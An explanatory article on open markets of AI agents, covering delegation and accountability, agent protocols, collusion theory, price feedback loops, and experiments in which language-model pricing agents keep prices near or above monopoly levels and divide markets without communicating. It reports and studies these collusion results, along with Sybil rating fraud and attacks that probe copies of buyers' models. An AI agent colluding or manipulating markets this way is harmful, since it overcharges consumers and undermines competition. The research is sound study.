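# Open markets of AI agents: collusion, coordination failure and accountability

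## What an open market of AI agents is

An open market of AI agents is a market where software from many builders finds trading partners, negotiates and pays on behalf of people and firms, and where no single operator controls all of that software. The goods may be physical, such as a used phone or a hotel room, or digital, such as a dataset or an hour of computing time. Algorithms have bought and sold shares for decades, but general-purpose software that can trade is newer. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and deals with the software of companies its user has never heard of.

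Research on these markets focuses on three risks. Agents that set prices may collude to keep them high. A market may fail as a whole even if each agent follows its instructions. And if a task passes through several companies' software and causes damage, it may be hard to tell who is responsible.

### Agents, principals and delegation chains

de Santana and Cortiz (2026), in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, start from the classical definition, under which anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is an agent. A thermostat passes that test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Australian government paid for, use a narrower one. Their agent is a large language model plus two layers of ordinary software. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, such as a web browser or a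 payment service. The harness runs a loop: the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A chatbot that drafts a message to a seller is not an agent in this sense. Software that sends the message, reads the reply and makes a counter-offer is. The harness can also contain checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step, so an agent's freedom is partly a design choice.

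An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, which may hand it on again. The delegation chain is the sequence of actors from the principal to the agent that finally acts. Permissions should generally narrow along the chain. For example, an agent hired to find a phone doesn't need access to the buyer's whole bank account. Reid and colleagues warn, though, that a receiving agent tends to treat a request from further up the chain as approved by the principal.

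Words such as "negotiate", "promise" and "collude" here describe what the software does and the effects of its actions. Reid and colleagues give a similar caution about their own terms. The caution matters most for "collude", which in everyday use implies intent.

### A used phone for $200

A person asks an assistant to buy a used phone for at most $200. The assistant hires a specialist agent from another company to search second-hand listings and negotiate. The specialist agrees on $185 with a seller's agent that has already promised the phone to someone else.

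The purchase looks like a deal between two people, but many more parties have a hand in it.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Sets the task and the $200 limit | Leaves out a condition, such as a delivery date |
| Provider of the assistant | Decides what the assistant may spend and to whom it may delegate | Allows more than the buyer expects |
| Provider of the specialist agent | Supplies the agent that searches and bargains | Omits a check that the phone is still free |
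| Seller | Owns the phone and instructs an agent to sell it | Lists the phone on two sites |
| Provider of the seller's agent | Supplies the agent that answers offers | Keeps no record of earlier promises |
| Model developers | Train the language models inside the agents | Release a model that loses track of commitments in long exchanges |
| Market operator | Runs the listing site or registry | Has no lock against double sales |
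| Payment provider | Moves the money | Pays out before delivery |
| The other buyer, perhaps with an agent too | Holds the earlier promise | Nothing, but may lose the phone all the same |

The agents in a bargain may run on different models or on the same one, in which case a single developer made the model that both sides use.

If the phone never arrives, attribution means establishing which agent acted and for whom. Accountability also requires an identifiable party to explain the act, correct it or pay for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible origins of an agent's harmful act: the underlying model, the software around it, faulty data in the request, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, misalignment that arises only through interaction, and faulty safeguards. The paper adds that who is liable may depend on the cause and on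 whether anyone can definitively establish it. To the buyer, a memory failure in the model, a missing database field and a dishonest seller would all look the same.

### What separates an open market from a platform

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. If one company ran all the agents in the phone example, it could compare their records and reserve the phone as soon as one of them promised it. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents to a shared environment and accept its rules, so a marketplace could forbid double promises and expel a provider that makes them. In an open environment, no central body governs the participants. Some may voluntarily adopt common standards, but it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent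 by default.

A firm can enter an open market of AI agents without meaning to. For example, a shop may build a sales agent for human customers, believing it controls the whole system, but a customer can then send their own agent.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralised infrastructure for agents, uses a similar test: no single platform controls the full workflow of a task, although individual stages may have a broker. The market in the phone example can therefore be open even if the listing site has an owner, so long as that owner does not also control the agents on both sides.

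Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely deliberately connected them. Customer-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict guardrails, and consumers' own agents were only starting to use these services. The consultation covered a selection of firms, so it shows early practice but does not measure volume.

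### Finding, talking, trusting, paying

Agents whose owners don't know each other need a way to find partners, exchange messages, establish trust and make payments. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers finding and messaging. An agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what it can do. The protocol also gives both sides a common format for tasks, messages and finished results. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but that figure doesn't measure how much trade takes place.

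An Agent Card is a self-description, so a dishonest seller can write an appealing one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the existing protocols deal with communication but not trust. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, addresses this gap with shared registries of identities, ratings and outside checks. Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol, in May 2025. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that x402 lets a server quote its terms and collect a digital-currency payment within an ordinary web request. Google's AP2 protocol adds signed mandates, which record what the buyer authorised.

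The purchase can still fail even if all of these work. Sun and colleagues divide a task into discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement (one completed payment) and dispute, and they argue that a guarantee from one stage is often lost at the next. In the phone example, the registry correctly confirms the identity of the seller's agent, but it doesn't check whether the phone is free. The price is correctly below $200. The payment is validly authorised, but AP2 and x402 don't require proof that the seller has delivered. Sun and colleagues also assessed whether 12 systems and standards guarantee that work that breaks the agreed terms won't be accepted. None supported this guarantee fully, seven supported it in part or under extra assumptions, and five didn't support it. These ratings are based mainly on what the designs and their documents promise, and they don't measure how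 often real purchases go wrong.

### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". They distinguish intentional economies, which someone designed for a purpose, from emergent ones, which grew out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. They also describe an economy as permeable or impermeable, depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other.

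A laboratory simulation in which agents trade play money is intentional and nearly impermeable. A supervised pilot with real goods is intentional and permeable. An emergent economy could stay partly impermeable if agents and people found it awkward to transact with each other. The phone purchase is emergent, because nobody designed the market as a whole, and permeable, because it involves real money and a real phone.

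Tomašev and colleagues expect the world to drift toward that last combination. Permeability results from human choices, but no single actor controls it, so anyone who wants a barrier faces a collective action problem. They worry about contagion like that of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in the United States stock market that researchers commonly attribute to trading algorithms reacting to one another. In a permeable agent economy, a similar spiral could reach household savings and ordinary firms. One partial barrier they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for dollars.

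Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully emergent and permeable "sandbox" is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy, with no boundary around them. The term is still useful because it makes the degree of separation look like something people could choose. The paper's forecast of drift is an assumption, not a finding, and the sparse connections that Reid and colleagues saw in 2026 suggest that the drift had not gone far by then.

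### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where another outcome would have left someone better off and nobody worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, and markets are the standard case because buyers depend on sellers competing.

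Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that separately competent agents can be incompatible, but because the conflict was built into the training, it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary deployments. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents communicate better. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

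In the phone market, the assistant and the specialist miscoordinate if both serve the buyer but fail to communicate that the phone must be unlocked. Conflict arises if the buyer and seller would both gain from a sale at $185, but their agents bargain until the deal collapses. Sellers' agents collude if they all keep the prices of similar phones near $200 when competition would have lowered them.

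The double promise itself is harder to classify. It looks like conflict if the seller's agent made it deliberately, to keep a second buyer in reserve, but if the agent lost track of its promises, the cause is incompetence, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately as a risk factor. "Coordination failure" is a wider term for a bad collective outcome that results from how agents' actions combine and that no agent intended. It covers miscoordination and much of conflict.

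### Prices and false identities

Suppose two sellers' agents offer comparable phones. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone; game theorists call this the Nash equilibrium of a single period. It need not equal cost, because a seller whose phone differs a little from the rival's can keep some margin without any collusion. The monopoly price is what one owner of both businesses would charge to earn the most in total. A price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, and researchers often place it on an index:

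price index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. If the competitive price of a phone is $150 and the monopoly price is $200, a price of $180 gives an index of 0.6.

At $180, each seller is tempted to charge a little less and take the other's customers. Punishment is a response by the rival that makes this undercutting unprofitable, such as a period of very low prices. When sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each expects to be punished for undercutting, economists call this tacit collusion. Explicit collusion involves communication between the sellers. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for software whose communication may look nothing like a conversation.

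A high index does not prove collusion, because an agent that never tries a low price will also charge too much, whatever its rivals do.

Ratings can be faked with Sybil identities, which are many apparently separate accounts controlled by one party. The phone's seller could open fifty accounts and have each praise the selling agent in a reputation registry, the shared record of ratings that other agents consult before they deal with a stranger. Sun and colleagues point out that tying each account to a cryptographic key does not help much, because one person can hold fifty keys. Tomašev and colleagues suggest credentials that prove a unique human stands behind an account, which would address this but would require an identity check.

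### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economic theory can show that high prices or instability follow from stated assumptions about sellers and buyers, but not that real agents meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments that put actual language models into simulated markets give the best evidence about causes, because researchers can change one condition at a time. However, these markets are small, artificial and nearly "impermeable", in the terms of Tomašev and colleagues, whereas the worry is about permeable markets. The experiments also seldom reproduce the mix of software in an open market. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2025 that testing such a mix needs agents from different laboratories, and that no framework yet required or enabled the laboratories to run these tests.

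A trial with real goods involves people who care about what they buy and sell, but one trial in one setting is weak evidence of how often a problem occurs elsewhere. Records of deployed systems come from actual use, and anyone can read blockchain records. Blockchain records show that money moved between two accounts, but it takes further evidence to establish whether the accounts belonged to independent parties and whether the seller delivered anything.

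Statutes and court rulings establish what duties exist and who has them. Courts have hardly dealt with agents that trade with other agents, so much legal analysis extends rules made for people, firms and simpler pricing software. Tests can show that a safeguard reduces a particular harm under the conditions of the test. But a seller with money at stake may look for a way around the safeguard, and a test with a fixed set of agents won't show this.

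## What economic theory predicts about collusion and instability

Economists had a theory of tacit collusion long before software set prices. It describes when the threat of punishment is enough to keep sellers from undercutting one another. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives the standard version.

### When colluding pays

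Suppose two firms sell the same refurbished phone, which costs each of them $150. Ten people a day buy one, and nobody will pay more than $200. Because the phones are identical, buyers choose the cheaper seller, and competition drives the price down to $150, where neither firm makes a profit. If both charge $200 instead, they share a profit of $500 a day. If one firm then drops its price to $199, it gets all ten customers and makes $490 that day. Its rival responds by cutting its price to $150 permanently, and neither firm makes a profit again.

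Whether undercutting is worth it depends on how much a seller values later profit. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar earned one period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient seller has a d close to 1. If n identical sellers equally share a monopoly profit of M per period, keeping the price high is worth

M/n + d × M/n + d² × M/n + … = (M/n) ÷ (1 − d)

Undercutting is worth M now and nothing later. So colluding pays if (M/n) ÷ (1 − d) is at least M, which simplifies to

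d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each of ten colluding sellers gets only a tenth of the profit but could take all of it for a day by undercutting the others.

The derivation assumes that sellers have identical goods and costs, that demand is steady, that no new seller arrives, and that one seller can serve every customer. It also assumes that everyone sees a price cut by the next period and that the punishment lasts forever. The punishment must also be credible, so Ivaldi and colleagues require that rivals find it in their own interest to carry it out. This condition holds here because once one firm charges $150, the other can't gain by charging anything else.

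If rivals take k periods to react, the undercutting seller keeps the whole profit for k periods, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The table gives the lowest daily discount factor, d, at which colluding pays. With two sellers and a seven-day delay, d must be at least 0.5 to the power of 1/7, or about 0.91.

| Sellers | Rivals react after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
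| 2 | 0.50 | 0.906 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.9965 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.9997 |

These thresholds are easy to meet if d reflects only the interest rate. At 5% interest a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 0.99987 dollars today, which is above every number in the table. On this formula, even a hundred sellers that need a month to react could sustain the monopoly price. Sellers' impatience alone therefore gives buyers little protection in a market where sellers react within a day.

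The discount factor also falls if a seller might leave the market. A firm with a 10% chance of leaving each day has a d of about 0.9, which is only just high enough to sustain collusion among ten sellers who react to each other's prices the next day. Someone selling a single used phone has no later sales to lose, so the threat of future punishment can't keep them colluding. The theory gives more reason to worry about dealers that sell every day, and perhaps about a provider whose agent sets prices for thousands of occasional sellers.

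### Entry, speed and visibility

Open agent markets change several of these conditions at once, and not all in the same direction.

Free entry is the strongest force against collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues extend the two-seller case by supposing that, with probability e in each later period, a newcomer arrives for one period and sells at cost. The threshold becomes 1 ÷ (2 − e), which is 0.67 if a newcomer arrives half the time and 0.91 if one arrives nine times in ten. As e approaches 1, so does the threshold, until no amount of patience is enough. When entry is this likely, the established sellers expect to lose most of their future profit anyway, so the threat of a price war does little to deter them from undercutting each other.

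Anyone with a server can in principle enter an open agent market, but buyers' agents may filter out sellers with no ratings. The reputation registry that protects buyers from fraud would then also protect established sellers from competition. The model also assumes that the newcomer undercuts existing sellers. If the newcomer's agent copies the going price instead, its entry adds little competition.

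Fast reactions help sustain collusion because a seller who undercuts the others gains extra profit only until they respond. That may take a week if a person checks prices weekly, but an agent can respond within seconds. Buyers can make collusion harder by placing larger, less frequent orders. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk, which gave sellers more to gain by undercutting on each contract and delayed any retaliation until the next one. Buyers' agents could try something similar by pooling many small orders.

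A seller can only punish a price cut that it detects. In another version of the model, each of two sellers sees only its own sales, and on some days no customers come. A seller with no sales can't tell whether its rival undercut it or no customers came. If the chance of a day without customers is z, the threshold for collusion becomes 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − z)). It rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when one day in five has no customers, and collusion is impossible when half the days have none. Even when collusion is possible, sellers have to start price wars after some days when nobody cheated, because otherwise undercutting would go unpunished.

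Public listings make detection easy, but agents that negotiate may hide the final price. In the phone purchase described earlier, rivals could see the listing but not the $185 the two agents agreed on. Whether open agent markets are more transparent than ordinary ones therefore depends on whether sellers post fixed prices or bargain in private.

Sellers also have to arrive at the same high price without discussing it. Ivaldi and colleagues expect this to be harder in a larger group, although they note that little research supports this intuition. It might be easier for agents built on the same language model, because similar instructions and data could lead them to similar prices. Differences between sellers should make collusion harder. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), an impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller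 with poor data can't reliably detect a rival's price cut. Their experiments with mixed pairs of agents broadly support these predictions.

In theory, entry matters more on balance than reaction speed, because even fast reactions can't save a cartel if newcomers constantly undercut it. But entry protects much less against collusion if buyers avoid unrated sellers, or if newcomers run the same model as the cartel's members and choose the same price.

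### Why a high price is not proof

An agent can overcharge without colluding if it never tries a low price or if it uses a fixed markup that nobody reviewed. Ivaldi and colleagues describe another case, "individual rivalry", in which a few firms each choose the price that is best for them alone and still charge well above cost.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) defines collusion by how rivals would respond to a price cut. Prices that move together are not enough to establish it. In the pricing game the paper studies, a firm that cares only about today's profit still cuts its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar its rival cuts, because its own best price falls when its rival becomes cheaper. To count as punishment, a response has to exceed that baseline and cause the firm that undercut to lose money by doing so.

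Keppo and colleagues defend measuring outcomes instead. They argue that high prices hurt consumers whatever process produces them, and that authorities pursue human cartels without knowing how the executives reasoned. This is a good argument for treating high prices as a harm, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Making prices harder for rivals to see could weaken a cartel that depends on punishment, but it would do nothing about two agents that each add a fixed markup and ignore each other.

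### A $23 million textbook

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how the biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices for over a week and worked out the rules that set them.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full cycle multiplied both prices by

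0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

An increase of almost 27% a day doubles a price in about three days. At that rate, a price starting at $100 would take a little over seven weeks to reach $23,698,655.93, the peak that bordeebook's copy hit on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath apparently wanted to price just below its only rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book. It had far more customer ratings, so it could list a copy at a higher price and, if anyone ordered, buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. Together, the rules create a feedback loop because each seller sets its price by multiplying the other's by a fixed factor. If the product of the two factors is above 1, prices grow without limit, and if it is below 1, they shrink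 until something stops them. For example, two sellers that both used profnath's rule would cut their prices by about 0.3% every cycle.

The book is also a clear case of a very high price without collusion. At those prices there was presumably no shared profit for the sellers to protect, and a monopolist would have charged far less.

The damage was slight because nobody had to buy the book and the loop ran only once a day. Agents that repriced every second would have raised the price from $100 to $23 million in under a minute. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, so this particular failure is easy to prevent once someone has thought of it.

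### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the loop ran through real trades and involved far more participants. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells very quickly, were among the first buyers. They soon passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added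 only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report, as excerpted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

That trading created volume without creating lasting demand. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, explains the consequence: since the program tied its sales to volume, the burst of trading made it sell faster. A simplified calculation shows when such a loop feeds itself. If each contract sold generates m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program responds by selling 0.09 × m more. Sales grow once m exceeds about 11, just as the book's price grew once the product of two factors exceeded 1. (The real market had many other sources of volume, so 11 is not an estimate of where the danger began.)

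The E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, by trading ahead of slower participants in the direction the price was already moving. The regulators' account is not independent confirmation, because it drew partly on an early version of the same analysis. An SEC staff report (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may worsen periods of stress.

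The bookselling loop ended when a seller changed its price, while the futures loop ended, or at least paused, because one exchange could halt all trading in the contract. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of such pauses, with a coordinated reopening. But an operator can pause trading only on the venues it controls. While the E-Mini was recovering, some individual shares kept falling on other venues, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. In an open agent market, a listing site could stop its own sales, but agents could keep trading elsewhere.

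### The same mistake at the same time

Neither loop required the programs to be alike. If many agents run the same model, a market can also fail because they all make the same mistake.

If a hundred buyers' agents each have a 5% chance of accepting a fake phone listing and their errors are independent, about five will accept it, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If they all run the same model with the same instructions and give the same answer, about five in 100 such listings will fool every agent and the rest will fool none. The average loss is the same, but the losses happen all at once. A fraudster can also test listings on a copy of the model until one works.

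Using different models gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If buyers' agents all move to the best models available, their judgements may be less varied than the number of brands suggests.

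Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. That gap overstates the effect of shared errors, because part of it must reflect real differences between applicants, on which good judges should agree. Results from multiple-choice questions and CVs also don't show how similarly agents would set prices or panic, but they do make it unsafe to assume that agents' judgments are independent.

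### What the theory leaves open

Even when its assumptions hold, the collusion condition shows only that high prices are possible. Two patient phone sellers could sustain a price of $200, but they could also sustain $170 or compete at $150, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not predict which will happen.

The condition is also hard to apply to language models, because a model's discount factor can't be looked up. A model can be instructed to maximise profit over a year, but only an experiment can show whether it will then give up a sale today to earn more next month. For this reason, Keppo and colleagues use their equations as a benchmark and do not claim that the agents solve them.

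Some agents depart from the theory for reasons unrelated to patience. Changing the unit of currency should not affect the price index, since a phone is worth the same whether it is priced in dollars or cents. Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts in their market by ten and found that the index changed for some language models, which suggests that those models were anchoring on the numbers. Such an agent might overcharge in a market where the formula rules out collusion, or undercharge where the formula permits it. Testing whether an agent would punish a rival requires forcing the rival to cut its price and observing how the agent responds.

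## Experiments in which pricing agents keep prices high

Economists can let pricing software set prices repeatedly in a simulated market to test whether it will give up a sale today to earn more later. Most of the experiments described here use a market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs $1 to supply. When a seller raises its price, some of its customers switch to its rival and others stop buying altogether. The competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92.

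### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, an older and much simpler technique than a language model. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. In this market there are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

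new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next situation)

Here a is the weight on the latest round and d is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The program starts with no information about the market and chooses prices at random. Over time, it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate instead.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profit:

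profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the average profit index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. Punishment sustained these profits. After one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually raised their prices back to the earlier level.

The controls help rule out the possibility that profits were high only because the programs had failed to learn. Programs without memory of past prices, which could not punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16. With one typical group of settings, the programs' strategies were best responses to each other in about half the sessions, so neither program could have gained by changing its strategy alone.

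The experiment's weakness is that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about 19 months at one price a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let software charge random prices for long, and few markets would stay the same while it learned.

Some evidence suggests that pricing software affects margins in real markets. Assad and colleagues, whose work several of the later papers cite, found that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both stations had adopted such software, but not when only one had. This pattern fits collusion, although it doesn't show how the software worked.

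### Language models in the same market

A language model needs no training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received its instructions, its cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was software. They couldn't exchange messages, so they could coordinate only through prices.

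Fish and colleagues instructed their pricing agents to make long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion. They tested two endings to these instructions. In one, they repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

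Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first ending, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first ending consistently answered yes when asked whether undercutting a rival usually sells more, so the difference wasn't due to what the agents knew. An employee could write either version without thinking about competition law.

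Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They rewound the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such notes can therefore raise prices, but they were rare in the original runs. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. These are too few to show that avoiding price wars explains most of the effect.

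The agents' prices also tended to follow the rival's previous price up and down, as they would under a punishment strategy. This is weaker evidence, because even a seller that cares only about today's profit will partly follow a rival's price cut. Later experiments test for punishment more directly.

The revised paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, with random variation in demand and with products of unequal quality. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), an outside replication, kept the instructions and the market but used DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first ending, 16 of 21 runs finished above the competitive price, but only one finished above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price fell below the competitive level, and only 6 of 21 runs ended above it. The wording therefore affected prices with DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but the two versions did not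 both lead to high prices.

### Auctions and divided markets

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders in these auctions collude by keeping their bids low, which reduces the auctioneer's revenue.

Firms can also avoid competing by specialising in different products. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms chose how much of two products to supply, and each had a cost advantage in one. According to Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each withdrew from the product that the other could supply more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that they did so without communicating.

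If phone dealers did the same, one might sell only iPhones and the other only Android phones. Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, so this isn't entirely harmful. But buyers of each phone would have only one seller, and an investigator couldn't compare the dealers' prices for the same model.

*Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso on a kind of collusion in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of the language models that shop for consumers, and their strategies reinforce each other. Competition among sellers might not protect buyers from this, because the weakness is in the buyers' agents.

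### When sellers differ in patience or information

In most of these experiments, the sellers were copies of one another, but firms in an open market are likely to have different goals, data and software. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in a version of Calvano and colleagues' market, using agents built on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to use 0, which means ignoring future profit. In a separate test, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other couldn't.

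Each row of the table averages ten runs. The price index is calculated from the average prices.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Both impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One sees rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Larger and smaller DeepSeek model | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |

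Differences in patience or information removed more than half of the overcharge, but a difference in model size removed almost none of it. The larger model held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one gradually moved toward it. The pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a trained Q-learning program. These pairs never settled within 1,000 rounds, and their prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. These figures use the lower of the two sellers' final-round prices, so they understate what the average buyer paid.

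The word "fragile" in the paper's title fits the DeepSeek agents better than the GPT-5-mini agents in a smaller check. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 on average. A patient and an impatient one charged $2.00, and a pair with unequal information charged $2.09. Differences between the sellers still lowered the price, but all three averages were above the monopoly price of $1.92. Both mixed GPT-5-mini pairs charged more than two identical DeepSeek agents did.

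More sellers also made high prices harder to sustain, although the paper's percentages understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level. Three sellers charged $2.00 on average and four charged $1.63, while prices with five sellers didn't settle and ended at about $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for four sellers is only $1.33, so $1.63 is about 23% above it, not the paper's 11%. For three sellers, the demand formula gives a monopoly price of exactly $2.00, so those agents charged what a monopolist would, though its being a round number may have helped them arrive at it.

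### When sellers run different models

Lee instead gave every seller the same instructions and data, and varied which company made the model. Each market had four sellers. The four models, each from a different developer, were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All were cheap models with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Lee tested four markets in which every seller used the same model, six in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and one in which each seller used a different model. Lee ran each of these 11 markets 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

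With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all four charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to $1.50, its profit rises by about 70% and each rival's falls by about 60%.

The table shows averages for the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those rounds. The third column gives the profit index the mixed market would have had if it had matched the average of its models' own markets.

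| Sellers | Profit index | Average of the models' own markets | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | – | $1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | – | $2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | $1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | – | $2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 | 1 |
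| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 | 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 | 5 |

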